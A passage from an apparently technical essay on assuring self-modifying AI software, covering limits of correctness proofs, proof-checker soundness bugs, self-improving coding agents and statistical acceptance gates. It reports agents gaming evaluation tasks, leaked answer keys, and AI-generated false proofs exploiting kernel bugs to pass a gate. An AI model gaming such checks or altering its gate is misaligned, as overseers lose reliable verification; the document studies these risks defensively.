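On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. The people who assessed the threat doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a correctness proof could have prevented the false alarm. He concluded that it probably could not, for the following reasons:

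1. Designers describe the world through a model, which has to leave things out to be usable.
2. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model.
3. A proof shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification.
4. The proof therefore relates two descriptions based on the same model, and does not show that the model fits the world.

The model behind the Thule system left out the moon. Even if the program had perfectly matched a specification based on that model, the station would still have reported missiles at moonrise. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same limit, because they also rely on a model.

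Some of Smith's paper is out of date. In 1985 researchers could prove programs of up to several hundred lines, and he contrasted this with the ten million lines needed for a planned missile-defence system. AI agents now write millions of lines of proof in weeks, but his argument about models does not depend on a program's size. It implies that confidence in a model has to come from measurement and experience, not that models are usually wrong. Smith also thought proofs useful, because designers have to state their model explicitly to write one and often find bugs in the process.

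### From the intention to the specification

Smith illustrated the difficulty of writing a specification with a program that factors a number C. Its specification is:

`produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C`

Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This satisfies the specification but is useless. Requiring that neither A nor B be 1 still allows −1 and −14.

The intention can also change as it passes from one person to another. In another of Smith's examples, the public wants peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Eventually a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without giving the public what it wanted.

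A recent example concerns zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Lean describes how a general-purpose AI converted it to the Lean language and proved this theorem:

`if size(data) ≤ limit, then decompress(compress(data), limit) = data`

A programmer who later examined the converted library found two bugs, neither in the proved code. One, which no specification ruled out, allowed a denial-of-service attack, an attack that makes a program unavailable to its users. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs. The proof assumes that this software is correct.

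The most systematic evidence about such gaps comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which store copies of data on several servers and have to keep the copies consistent when servers crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and reported what they found to the developers. They found 16 bugs:

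| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
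| The verified protocols for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

IronFleet's program discarded duplicate requests, although its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this requirement and did not consider that a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include it.

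This kind of omission is especially risky for software that changes itself. While the code stays the same, users can depend on good behaviour that nobody specified. But a system that searches for faster versions of itself may remove any code that the specification does not require. If the booking program dropped its check for duplicate requests, a customer whose phone sent the same request twice would pay for two seats. The gate would accept the change because the count would still never go below zero.

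### The model of the environment

Chapar's proof depended on a false assumption about the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues showed that a duplicated message could replace a new value with an older one, and that a lost message could stop a server from ever showing the update. Chapar's developers answered that the consistency guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model assumes.

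A change to the booking program can make an assumption false in the same way. The proof for the seat-selling routine D assumes that no other program writes to c. Suppose that the program adds a second copy of D to serve mobile customers, and that one seat is left:

| Step | Event | Value of c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first copy finds that c is greater than 0 | 1 |
| 2 | The second copy finds that c is greater than 0 | 1 |
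| 3 | The first copy lowers c by one | 0 |
| 4 | The second copy lowers c by one | −1 |

Both copies contain exactly the code that the proof covers. A gate that examined only new or altered code would have nothing to check, so the gate also has to check whether a change affects the assumptions behind older proofs. A run-time monitor can check some of these assumptions.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is a well-known case of software reused outside the conditions it was designed for. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket left its flight path on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, then broke up and exploded. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the flight was normal for the first 36 seconds, until the main and backup inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's movement, failed simultaneously.

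SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* identifies the software fault as an overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space that a program has reserved for it. BTW Media argues that this was only the trigger and follows the board's longer chain of causes:

1. Ariane 5 inherited a function for aligning the inertial system from earlier software.
2. On Ariane 5's trajectory, a value became too large for a conversion that had no protection against overflow.
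3. The error shut down the processor, and the rocket's control system received invalid data about its movement.
4. The control system moved the engine nozzles in response, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

Writers sometimes cite this accident as a failure of formal verification, but no formal proof failed, because the case for the software did not rest on one. Engineers had justified the software for Ariane 4, and the project reused it on a rocket for which that justification was false. As a Hoare triple, the justification would have looked like this:

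`{v fits in the destination type} convert v {the result equals v}`

The triple is true for both rockets, but its precondition held only for Ariane 4. A proof could have exposed the problem if engineers had been required to derive the precondition from Ariane 5's own trajectory. A proof based on the old trajectory would have succeeded and given false confidence.

Self-modifying software risks the same mistake at every change. A successor may keep an old component and its valid proof but use the component under conditions that the proof does not cover. Unlike engineers designing a new rocket, the system may make thousands of these decisions, and none of them looks like the start of a new project.

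### Verified code and the code around it

Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in code that connected the verified part of a system to everything else. Nine of these 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. Each project's developers had written their own version of this code, which was usually only a few hundred lines long.

One bug appeared in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function built a list of the requests that a server had missed, calling itself once for each item. If a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, these calls used up the memory available to them and the program crashed. The function would have returned the right list on a machine with unlimited memory, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

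The researchers also looked for mistakes in the verified protocols during a search of more than eight months, but found none. For comparison, they examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use, and 12 of the 555 bugs in their sample were in the corresponding protocols. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, the location of the bugs is good evidence that verification worked where developers applied it. The researchers explain that a single mistake can make unverified code violate its specification, whereas a verified component can do so only if a second mistake, in the specification or tools, hides the one in the program.

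In a self-modifying system, the code around the verified part therefore needs attention even if it never changes. A new version may send larger messages or save its data more often, and so trigger a fault that the old version never did. A gate can reduce this risk by requiring a proof that each new version stays within limits that the surrounding code can handle. IronFleet's developers proved such a limit for message sizes, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in IronFleet's connecting code.

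### The compiler, the loader and the hardware

A compiler can mistranslate source code that has been proved correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs open, so Csmith writes only programs with a single meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version printed a different result from the others, that compiler was probably at fault.

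Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct. An early version mistranslated this expression:

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the result should be 1, but CompCert produced code that returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the part of the compiler that reads and interprets C code, which the proof did not cover. The main developer later extended the proof to cover more of that part.

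Two other bugs occurred because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on memory offsets. One type of instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, so the lowest value that fits is −32,768, but CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so the error did no harm.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the central, optimizing part of every compiler they tested except CompCert. After about six years of processor time, they had found no program that the version of CompCert then under development translated wrongly. Like the results for distributed systems, these findings suggest that the proof prevented errors in the code it covered, while errors remained in unproved code and in the description of the hardware.

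A self-modifying program recompiles its code after each change. Yang and colleagues observed that programmers can encounter compiler bugs quite often when they use a compiler in ways that are not well tested, for example by generating code automatically. An agent that writes unusual code may therefore trigger bugs that years of human use have not revealed. Proofs about machine code, such as those for SafeJIT and the Signal program, avoid this risk, but they still rely on a description of the processor and on the loader, which is also partly unverified in CakeML's Eval.

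A proved program can also fail because the hardware breaks. Smith mentions another American warning system in which a faulty chip put random digits into the number of Soviet missiles sighted. The program could have been correct for a working chip. After a memory fault, restoring a clean copy of the program may be enough to repair ordinary software. But when software derives each version from the last, a fault that corrupts stored code could pass into later versions, unless the gate checks the exact bytes the system will run and the system can return to an undamaged copy.

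### The proof checker

A proof checker usually has a small core, the kernel, that does the final check of each proof. If the kernel has a soundness bug, it may accept a proof of a contradiction, which can then be used to prove that any program meets any specification.

People found several faults of this kind in Lean during the summer of 2026, some with the help of AI. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called comparator, was not vulnerable.

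A more serious case followed within days. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. The disproof exploited the kernel's failure to check part of a complicated type definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers published a fix within an hour of his report.

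This bug also affected the recommended procedure. Lean (2026) reports that Nanoda, an independent checker for the same logic, did not have the bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that researchers have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

On 21 August, Lean (2026) released more fixes. One of them concerned how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. The kernel's test never wrongly says that two expressions are equal, but it sometimes misses an equality. To save time, the kernel stored each success in a way that also linked indirect matches:

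1. The kernel tests a and c directly and fails to recognize that they are equal.
2. It tests a and b, then b and c, and succeeds both times.
3. It now treats a and c as equal without testing them.

The conclusion in step 3 is true, but it let the same question have different answers at different times, and other parts of the kernel relied on consistent answers. An AI agent at OpenAI wrote two proofs that used this inconsistency to derive a contradiction. The developers fixed the problem by storing answers only for pairs that the kernel has actually tested.

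Faults outside the kernel can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company's researchers made Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem by exploiting a fault in a library function that extracts part of a text. They found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

| Fault reported or fixed in 2026 | Did another check catch it? |
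|---|---|
| Kernel bug of 22 July | Yes, the recommended procedure was not affected |
| Missing check in type definitions, 28 July | The recommended procedure did not; Nanoda lacked this bug but had another |
| Failure to recognize some malformed terms, 21 August | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would not |
| Inconsistent answers about equality, 21 August | Yes, Nanoda rejected both false proofs |
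| Memory error on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, 21 August | Nanoda was not affected |
| Library function for text, 9 September | The kernel itself was not at fault |

Lean also began to require a newer version of GMP, its library for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. A proof checker's trusted base can therefore include a memory manager and an arithmetic library as well as its kernel.

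Exploiting the kernel bugs took specially constructed input, so they probably affected few proofs that people wrote in good faith. The risk is greater for a gate for self-modifying software, because its proofs may come from an AI system that makes many attempts and learns from each rejection. Such a system could come across a kernel bug without intending to deceive. Proof-carrying updates make an unreliable source of proofs harmless only if the checker rejects every false proof.

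Fixing a soundness bug in a proof checker usually makes it accept fewer proofs, so the fixed checker meets the condition for replacing the old one without new axioms. The gate's operators should then recheck the proofs of all earlier changes. If a change's proof fails, they may have to undo every later change that depended on that change. They would need to do this from outside the system, in case the bad change had altered the gate.

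### Proofs about the physical world

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for building AI systems and infrastructure that people can prove safe. Their approach would extend proof-carrying code to physical devices, and an untrusted AI would supply both the designs and the proofs.

Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving such things. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. He added that engineers already have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, tested in many experiments, and that researchers are beginning to write these models in Lean.

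One critic answered that such models are approximations for particular uses, and that engineers build in large safety margins because they cannot model everything. Someone who knew only the fundamental laws of physics, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the forms ice takes under high pressure. Another participant defended Omohundro's view of physics, arguing that scientists know roughly what each approximation leaves out, but said he probably shared the doubts about verification.

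Another objection was that some properties are hard to specify. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that a series of ordinary requests from the program will not trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would have to describe that database and every other system the program might affect. A specification that covered the effects of synthetic DNA would have to describe human biology.

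Omohundro said his main aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that an attacker cannot extract a cryptographic key. He was not proposing to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. When a critic said that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, he agreed that this could be a huge problem.

He also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce soon, and the Signal project's results support that expectation. They do not address Dickson's objection, because the properties proved for Signal concern messages and keys, which people have defined exactly. A proof about a physical device depends on the accuracy of the measurements behind its model, and engineers take those measurements over a limited range of conditions. A self-modifying rocket controller could rely on its proofs while the rocket flew within that range.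 If the rocket began to fly a trajectory outside it, engineers would need new measurements before any proof about the flight could apply.

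## Testing each new version

Tests can expose failures that a proof misses, because they run the actual program with its compiler, libraries and hardware. For example, a test in which a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind would have crashed Verdi, although Verdi's proof was valid. But tests cover only the cases that testers try, so what testers can learn depends on how many cases they try and how they choose them.

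### What a run without failures shows

Suppose testers run the booking program on n sales, chosen at random from the kinds of sale it will handle in use, and it never fails. Let p be its failure rate, the chance that it fails on one such sale. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

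`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

A program with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If their plan allows for one failure, they need about 47,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If one attempted sale in 10,000 involves a full train, 30,000 random trials have a 95% chance of exposing the routine that leaves out the check for free seats. A tester who thinks of trying a full train will find the fault in one trial, but testers can't use such targeted tests to estimate a failure rate because they are not a random sample of real sales.

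Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli argued in 1993. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Yudkowsky's billion changes would be even harder to justify by testing alone, since showing a risk of one in 100 billion per change would require about 300 billion trial changes without a catastrophe.

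Each time software changes itself, the number of trials, n, returns to zero. At one second per trial, 30,000 trials take more than eight hours on one machine. An agent that changed itself every hour would need at least nine machines to test each version before writing the next.

### Evidence from earlier versions

Testers might avoid starting again if the old version's record provides evidence about the new one. Littlewood and colleagues (2020), cited in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), studied how to assess the reliability of a system that replaces an older one and is thought to be better.

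If each new version is only thought to be no worse than the last, the doubts add up. Suppose engineers believe, after long testing, that there is a 5% chance that the old version's failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that the new version is worse than the old one. The new version's rate can be above 1 in 10,000 only if the old version's rate was already above it or the new version is worse, so the chance of that is at most 15%. After ten changes with the same doubt about each, the limit is 105%, so the original tests no longer guarantee anything about the latest version's failure rate.

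Engineers can keep more of the old evidence if they know which cases a change affects. If a change alters the program's behaviour on at most 1 sale in 100,000, it can raise the failure rate by at most 1 in 100,000, even if the new code fails on every affected sale. The bound of 1 in 10,000 would then rise only to 1.1 in 10,000. However, someone has to establish that the change affects so few sales, and one way to do so is a proof about the code.

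### Agents that keep changes that score well

Most agents that edit their own code rely on far fewer tests than this. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe as a practical relative of Schmidhuber's design. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so their system tests each change on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring.

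The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few successors.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
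3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then tests the more promising agents on more tasks.
5. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

The language model itself does not change. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Successful changes included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant language model fees.

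The gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used while evolving, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. This is good evidence that the changes were useful beyond the tasks used to select them.

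The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, so it is not a strict gate. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have missed this path. Designers can combine the two approaches by letting the search explore weaker versions in isolation and applying a strict gate only to the version that people will use.

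Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia developed this idea in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in 2025. It judges an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can rank highly if its successors do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes a theorem from that work: under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, nobody knows the true value because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes the measure as a way to approximate the Gödel-machine ideal.

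### Changing the part that makes the changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent follows a fixed procedure, written by people, to look for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Each of their HyperAgents combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

On Polyglot, HyperAgents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also improved at other kinds of work, such as predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, where their accuracy on unseen test cases rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of this gain came from learning to format them correctly.

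The most informative experiment tested the meta agents separately from the task agents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Each meta agent started from the original task agent, which scored 0. After 50 attempts, the best agents built by the evolved meta agents typically reached 62% accuracy, while the best built by the original meta agent typically still scored 0. The evolved meta agents had therefore become better at making changes, which no single task agent's score would have shown before the experiment.

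Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a program that forecasts the effect of a change before anyone tests it:

1. The meta agent drafts a change.
2. The forecasting program uses a language model and the results of past changes to predict how the new version will do on each task.
3. If the predicted score, corrected for past bias, is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent may revise the draft once, using the forecast.
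4. The system tests the new version whatever the final forecast is.

The original agent solved 27 of 166 coding tasks that the system had not used for selection. The median gain over five runs was 22 tasks with forecasts and 9 without. But the forecasts took computing time, and when Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same computing budget, the advantage of forecasting in their main measure of progress fell from 46% to 11%.

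The meta agent also rewrites the forecasting program, and the system adopts the new version only if it predicts the results of later changes better than the current version does. A program cannot pass this test by memorizing results, since the results do not exist when the meta agent writes it. In 19 of 28 comparisons on coding tasks, the new version forecast individual task results better.

Bukatin worried that testing a new version requires running it, even though it may be dangerous. Forecasts could reduce this risk if a system skipped versions with bad predictions, but this one always runs them. In addition, the forecasts predict task scores, not safety.

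### Scores that mislead

A score from a small number of tasks is imprecise. If an agent solves half of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points. Choosing the highest-scoring of many agents adds to the error. If 80 agents each have a true success rate of 30% and attempt 50 tasks, the highest score will be about 46% on average, purely by luck.

The Polyglot results may partly reflect this effect. The best evolved agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. The seven-point difference is only about one standard error for 50 tasks, so it could also be chance. Either way, testers should measure the chosen version again on new tasks, as the studies of these systems did.

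A system can also raise its score without getting better at the work, as Moser and colleagues' theorem about evaluator hacking predicts. Zhang and colleagues hid their final test tasks from the agents, but they point out that agents can still game the tasks used during evolution. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that the code of both HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine accidentally leaked the answer key, though the effect on their published scores is unknown.

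The tests may also be wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper uses SWE-bench Verified because people had checked the benchmark's tasks and selected those that could be solved. "Verified" refers to this human check, not to formal proof. In February 2026, however, an OpenAI audit found tests in the benchmark that reject correct solutions.

A correct program can fail a test that requires more than the task description does. Suppose the task is to make the booking program report an error when a train is full, but the test accepts only the exact message "SOLD OUT". A program that prints "No seats left" completes the task but fails the test. If new versions must pass such a test to be accepted, it blocks good changes. It also favours agents that have seen the expected answer before or can guess it.

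Faulty tests distort a comparison between two versions less than they distort each version's score. If a test rejects every solution, both versions lose the same point and the difference between their scores stays the same. The comparison becomes misleading when one version has learned to satisfy the faulty tests, as a self-improving agent may do if it studies its past test results.

### Keeping the total risk finite

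Even an accurate test will accept a bad change occasionally. Over many changes these errors add up, and Scrivens asked whether a gate can limit the total risk while continuing to accept useful changes. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts change number n if the change is unsafe, and let uₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. He requires two things:

`δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite`

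`u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … is infinite`

The first condition rules out a constant error rate, however small, because the sum would eventually exceed any limit, so the gate must become stricter over time. The second condition rules out a gate that becomes so strict that it soon accepts nothing.

In his main example, the gate gives each change a score and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, which overlap. The separation, Δ, is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The best possible gate then satisfies:

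`u = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)`

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. If Δ is 1 and the gate lets δₙ shrink as 1/n², it soon rejects almost every safe change:

| Change | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 in 100 | 9.2% |
| 100th | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1,000th | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

Scrivens proved that the second sum is finite whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. The proof covers any gate of this kind whose scores for safe and unsafe changes overlap enough, not only those whose scores follow bell curves. He acknowledges that a gate could meet both conditions if δₙ shrank more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), whose sum is still finite.

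For a limited number of changes, he calculated the most that any such gate can achieve. Take a million changes and a total risk budget of 1, which is best spent evenly:

1. Each change gets an error rate of one in a million, so Φ⁻¹(δ) is about −4.75.
2. With a separation of 1, u is Φ(−3.75), or about 0.000087.
3. Over a million safe changes, the gate accepts about 87.

Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three real systems. At 0.09, the gate accepts only about 1.6 of the million safe changes. A gate that accepted one change in a million at random, without using the scores, would accept 1.

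### Is a verifier that much better?

Scrivens compares a gate based on scores with one that proves changes safe. The proof-based gate starts from a version known to be safe with a margin m. If changing the parameters by a distance d can worsen the system's behaviour by at most L × d, then every version within a distance of m/L from the starting version is safe. The gate accepts these versions and rejects the rest. Scrivens estimates that it would accept 500,000 of a million safe changes, while the score-based gate would accept 87.

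The figure of 500,000 depends on the assumption that the gate can prove half of all safe changes safe. He measured lower rates, 35.2% for the language model GPT-2 and 28.6% for a small controller with 240 parameters. These rates would reduce the figure to 352,000 or 286,000, still far more than 87.

A more serious problem is that every accepted version must stay close to the original. His strictly derived limits allow only three or four ordinary training steps before a model of GPT-2's size leaves the safe region, and about two for a model with seven billion parameters. To continue, someone would have to prove a new version safe with a new margin and use it as the next starting point. A rate measured around one starting point therefore does not show that a million successive changes could pass.

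The claim of zero errors also depends on L. For GPT-2, Scrivens estimated L from random trials and multiplied the estimate by five for safety, so it is not a proven limit. He then tested 50 versions inside the region and found them all safe, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that fewer than about 6% of such versions are unsafe. His proofs are unconditional only for smaller systems, with up to 17,408 parameters. The definition of "safe" for GPT-2 was also narrow, requiring only that a measure of how badly the model predicts text stay below twice its original value.

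His figures for score-based gates are pessimistic in some respects. The risk budget doesn't account for how many proposals are unsafe. If only one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, an error rate of one in a thousand leads to about one unsafe acceptance per million proposed changes. At a separation of 1, the gate could then accept about 18,000 safe changes instead of 87. The total number of useful acceptances would still be finite if the error rate kept shrinking fast enough.

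Testers can also increase the separation by running more tests. If one test separates safe from unsafe changes by 0.09, the average of 10,000 independent tests like it separates them by 9, because averaging makes the curves 100 times narrower. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million could then accept almost every safe one. This works only if the tests' errors are independent, because running more tests doesn't help if they all miss the same fault.

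Finally, the theorems assume that changes are continuous adjustments to numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Scrivens notes that they may not apply when the possible changes form a discrete set, as edits to source code do. The theorems therefore cannot be taken as a direct limit on systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. His general point, that a fixed amount of testing per change cannot support an ever stricter standard, still applies to these systems.

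### Gates with an error budget

Statistical gates make this relation between testing and risk explicit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence that a change raises a stated score. Their gate has a budget for the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. With a total budget of 5%, one way of dividing it is to allow attempt number k an error rate of:

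`αₖ = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1))`

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are, because 1/(k × (k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and all but the first and last terms cancel in the sum. The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most 5%.

The gate treats each proposal as follows:

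1. It freezes the old version, the new version and the rules of the test.
2. It reserves the next part of the budget before seeing any results.
3. It runs both versions on the same newly drawn test cases.
4. It installs the new version only if the evidence meets the reserved error rate. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. It records the part of the budget as spent, even if the test failed or was interrupted.

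Proposing a change and confirming it should be separate steps, because a system that tries hundreds of ideas on development data may choose one that scored well by luck. The gate tests that choice on fresh data, where the earlier luck does not help.

Later attempts need more evidence, although the number of tests grows slowly. Wu and colleagues give a number of tests that is always enough for one simple test:

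`n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²`

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the error rate allowed and β is the chance of missing the improvement. For an improvement of five percentage points and a 10% chance of missing it, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Error rate allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | About 9,500 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 20 million | About 25,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 20 trillion | About 40,000 |

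Other tests may need fewer cases, but a million attempts at this rate could require nearly 40 billion. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its best agents on only 200 SWE-bench tasks during evolution. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many cases.

### How well the budget works

Wu and colleagues tried their gate on a numerical program whose performance they could calculate exactly. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals. When the system accepted any change that looked better on eight test cases, 76.5% of the series included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the statistical gate, none did. The gate also produced a final program that solved slightly more problems, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many test runs. The risk of an error in a series could still be as high as 0.15% by the 3/n rule, or 0.19% by the slightly different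 method that Wu and colleagues used.

In this experiment, a simpler gate that allowed each proposal a 5% error rate, with no overall budget, also made no errors and used fewer tests. In separate simulations, the budget reduced the share of series with an error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the errors it prevented were accepted changes that had no effect, which do little harm, and the stricter gate also rejected more of the useful changes. The budget is therefore most valuable when a bad change would do serious harm. Unlike the simpler gate, it provides a guarantee over a long series.

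Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training a real image classifier. The first proposal, a lower learning rate (which makes each training adjustment smaller), improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 confirmation tests, and the gate installed it. The second scored 0.4 points higher in development but 0.02 points lower in confirmation, so the gate kept the previous version. A final check on different images found almost no difference between the two versions. These two decisions demonstrate the procedure but are too few to measure its error rate. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues stopped counting some of their earlier results as certified improvements because the evidence did not support that description.

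Limiting the number of tests per attempt becomes a problem over a long series of attempts. In one simulation with a limit of 512 tests, the gate had a 29% chance of detecting a modest improvement at an error rate of 5%, but only a 5% chance at the lower error rate allowed for the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues proved more generally that the expected number of accepted changes is finite if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one attempt can count. This result resembles Scrivens's conclusion and has the same remedy, which is to let testers gather stronger evidence as the series continues.

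Requiring a real improvement each time also guards against gradual decline. Some gates accept a new version if it is not much worse than the last one. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, 20 changes can lower the score by 20 points even though every change passed. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues (2021) with studying this problem in medical software, where it is known as bio-creep. This drift is simpler than the drift in Moser and colleagues' example of six tasks, because it shows in the tested score. A statistical gate does not prevent the drift in that example, since it protects only the score it measures.

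Its guarantee also requires that the system cannot alter the gate, the test data or the record of the budget. If the designers change the score or the test conditions, they need a new argument for the guarantee. They cannot simply restart the budget, because two budgets of 5% allow a total risk of up to 10%.

Testing is harder when an accepted change alters the conditions that the next test has to represent. If the booking program starts to offer group discounts, it will attract larger bookings, and the old sample of sales will no longer resemble real use. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, extends the statistical gate to correct for shifts that a change itself causes. The gate rejects the change when the evidence is unclear. Sengupta uses established statistical methods for the separate parts but does not claim to have proved the combination safe,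 because the agent that proposes the changes may learn to exploit any errors the tests still allow.

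## Checks while the program runs

A run-time monitor watches a running system and intervenes when a stated condition is about to fail. Testers have to start again after each change, but the monitor can stay the same while the rest of the system changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for software that controls physical equipment, recommends run-time monitoring when full verification is not feasible. The monitor limits what a learning component may do, so engineers do not have to verify the component itself.

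### A fixed check around a changing routine

The booking program could use a monitor as follows. Its changing routine, d, no longer writes to the seat counter. It only proposes a new count, p, and a fixed piece of code decides what happens:

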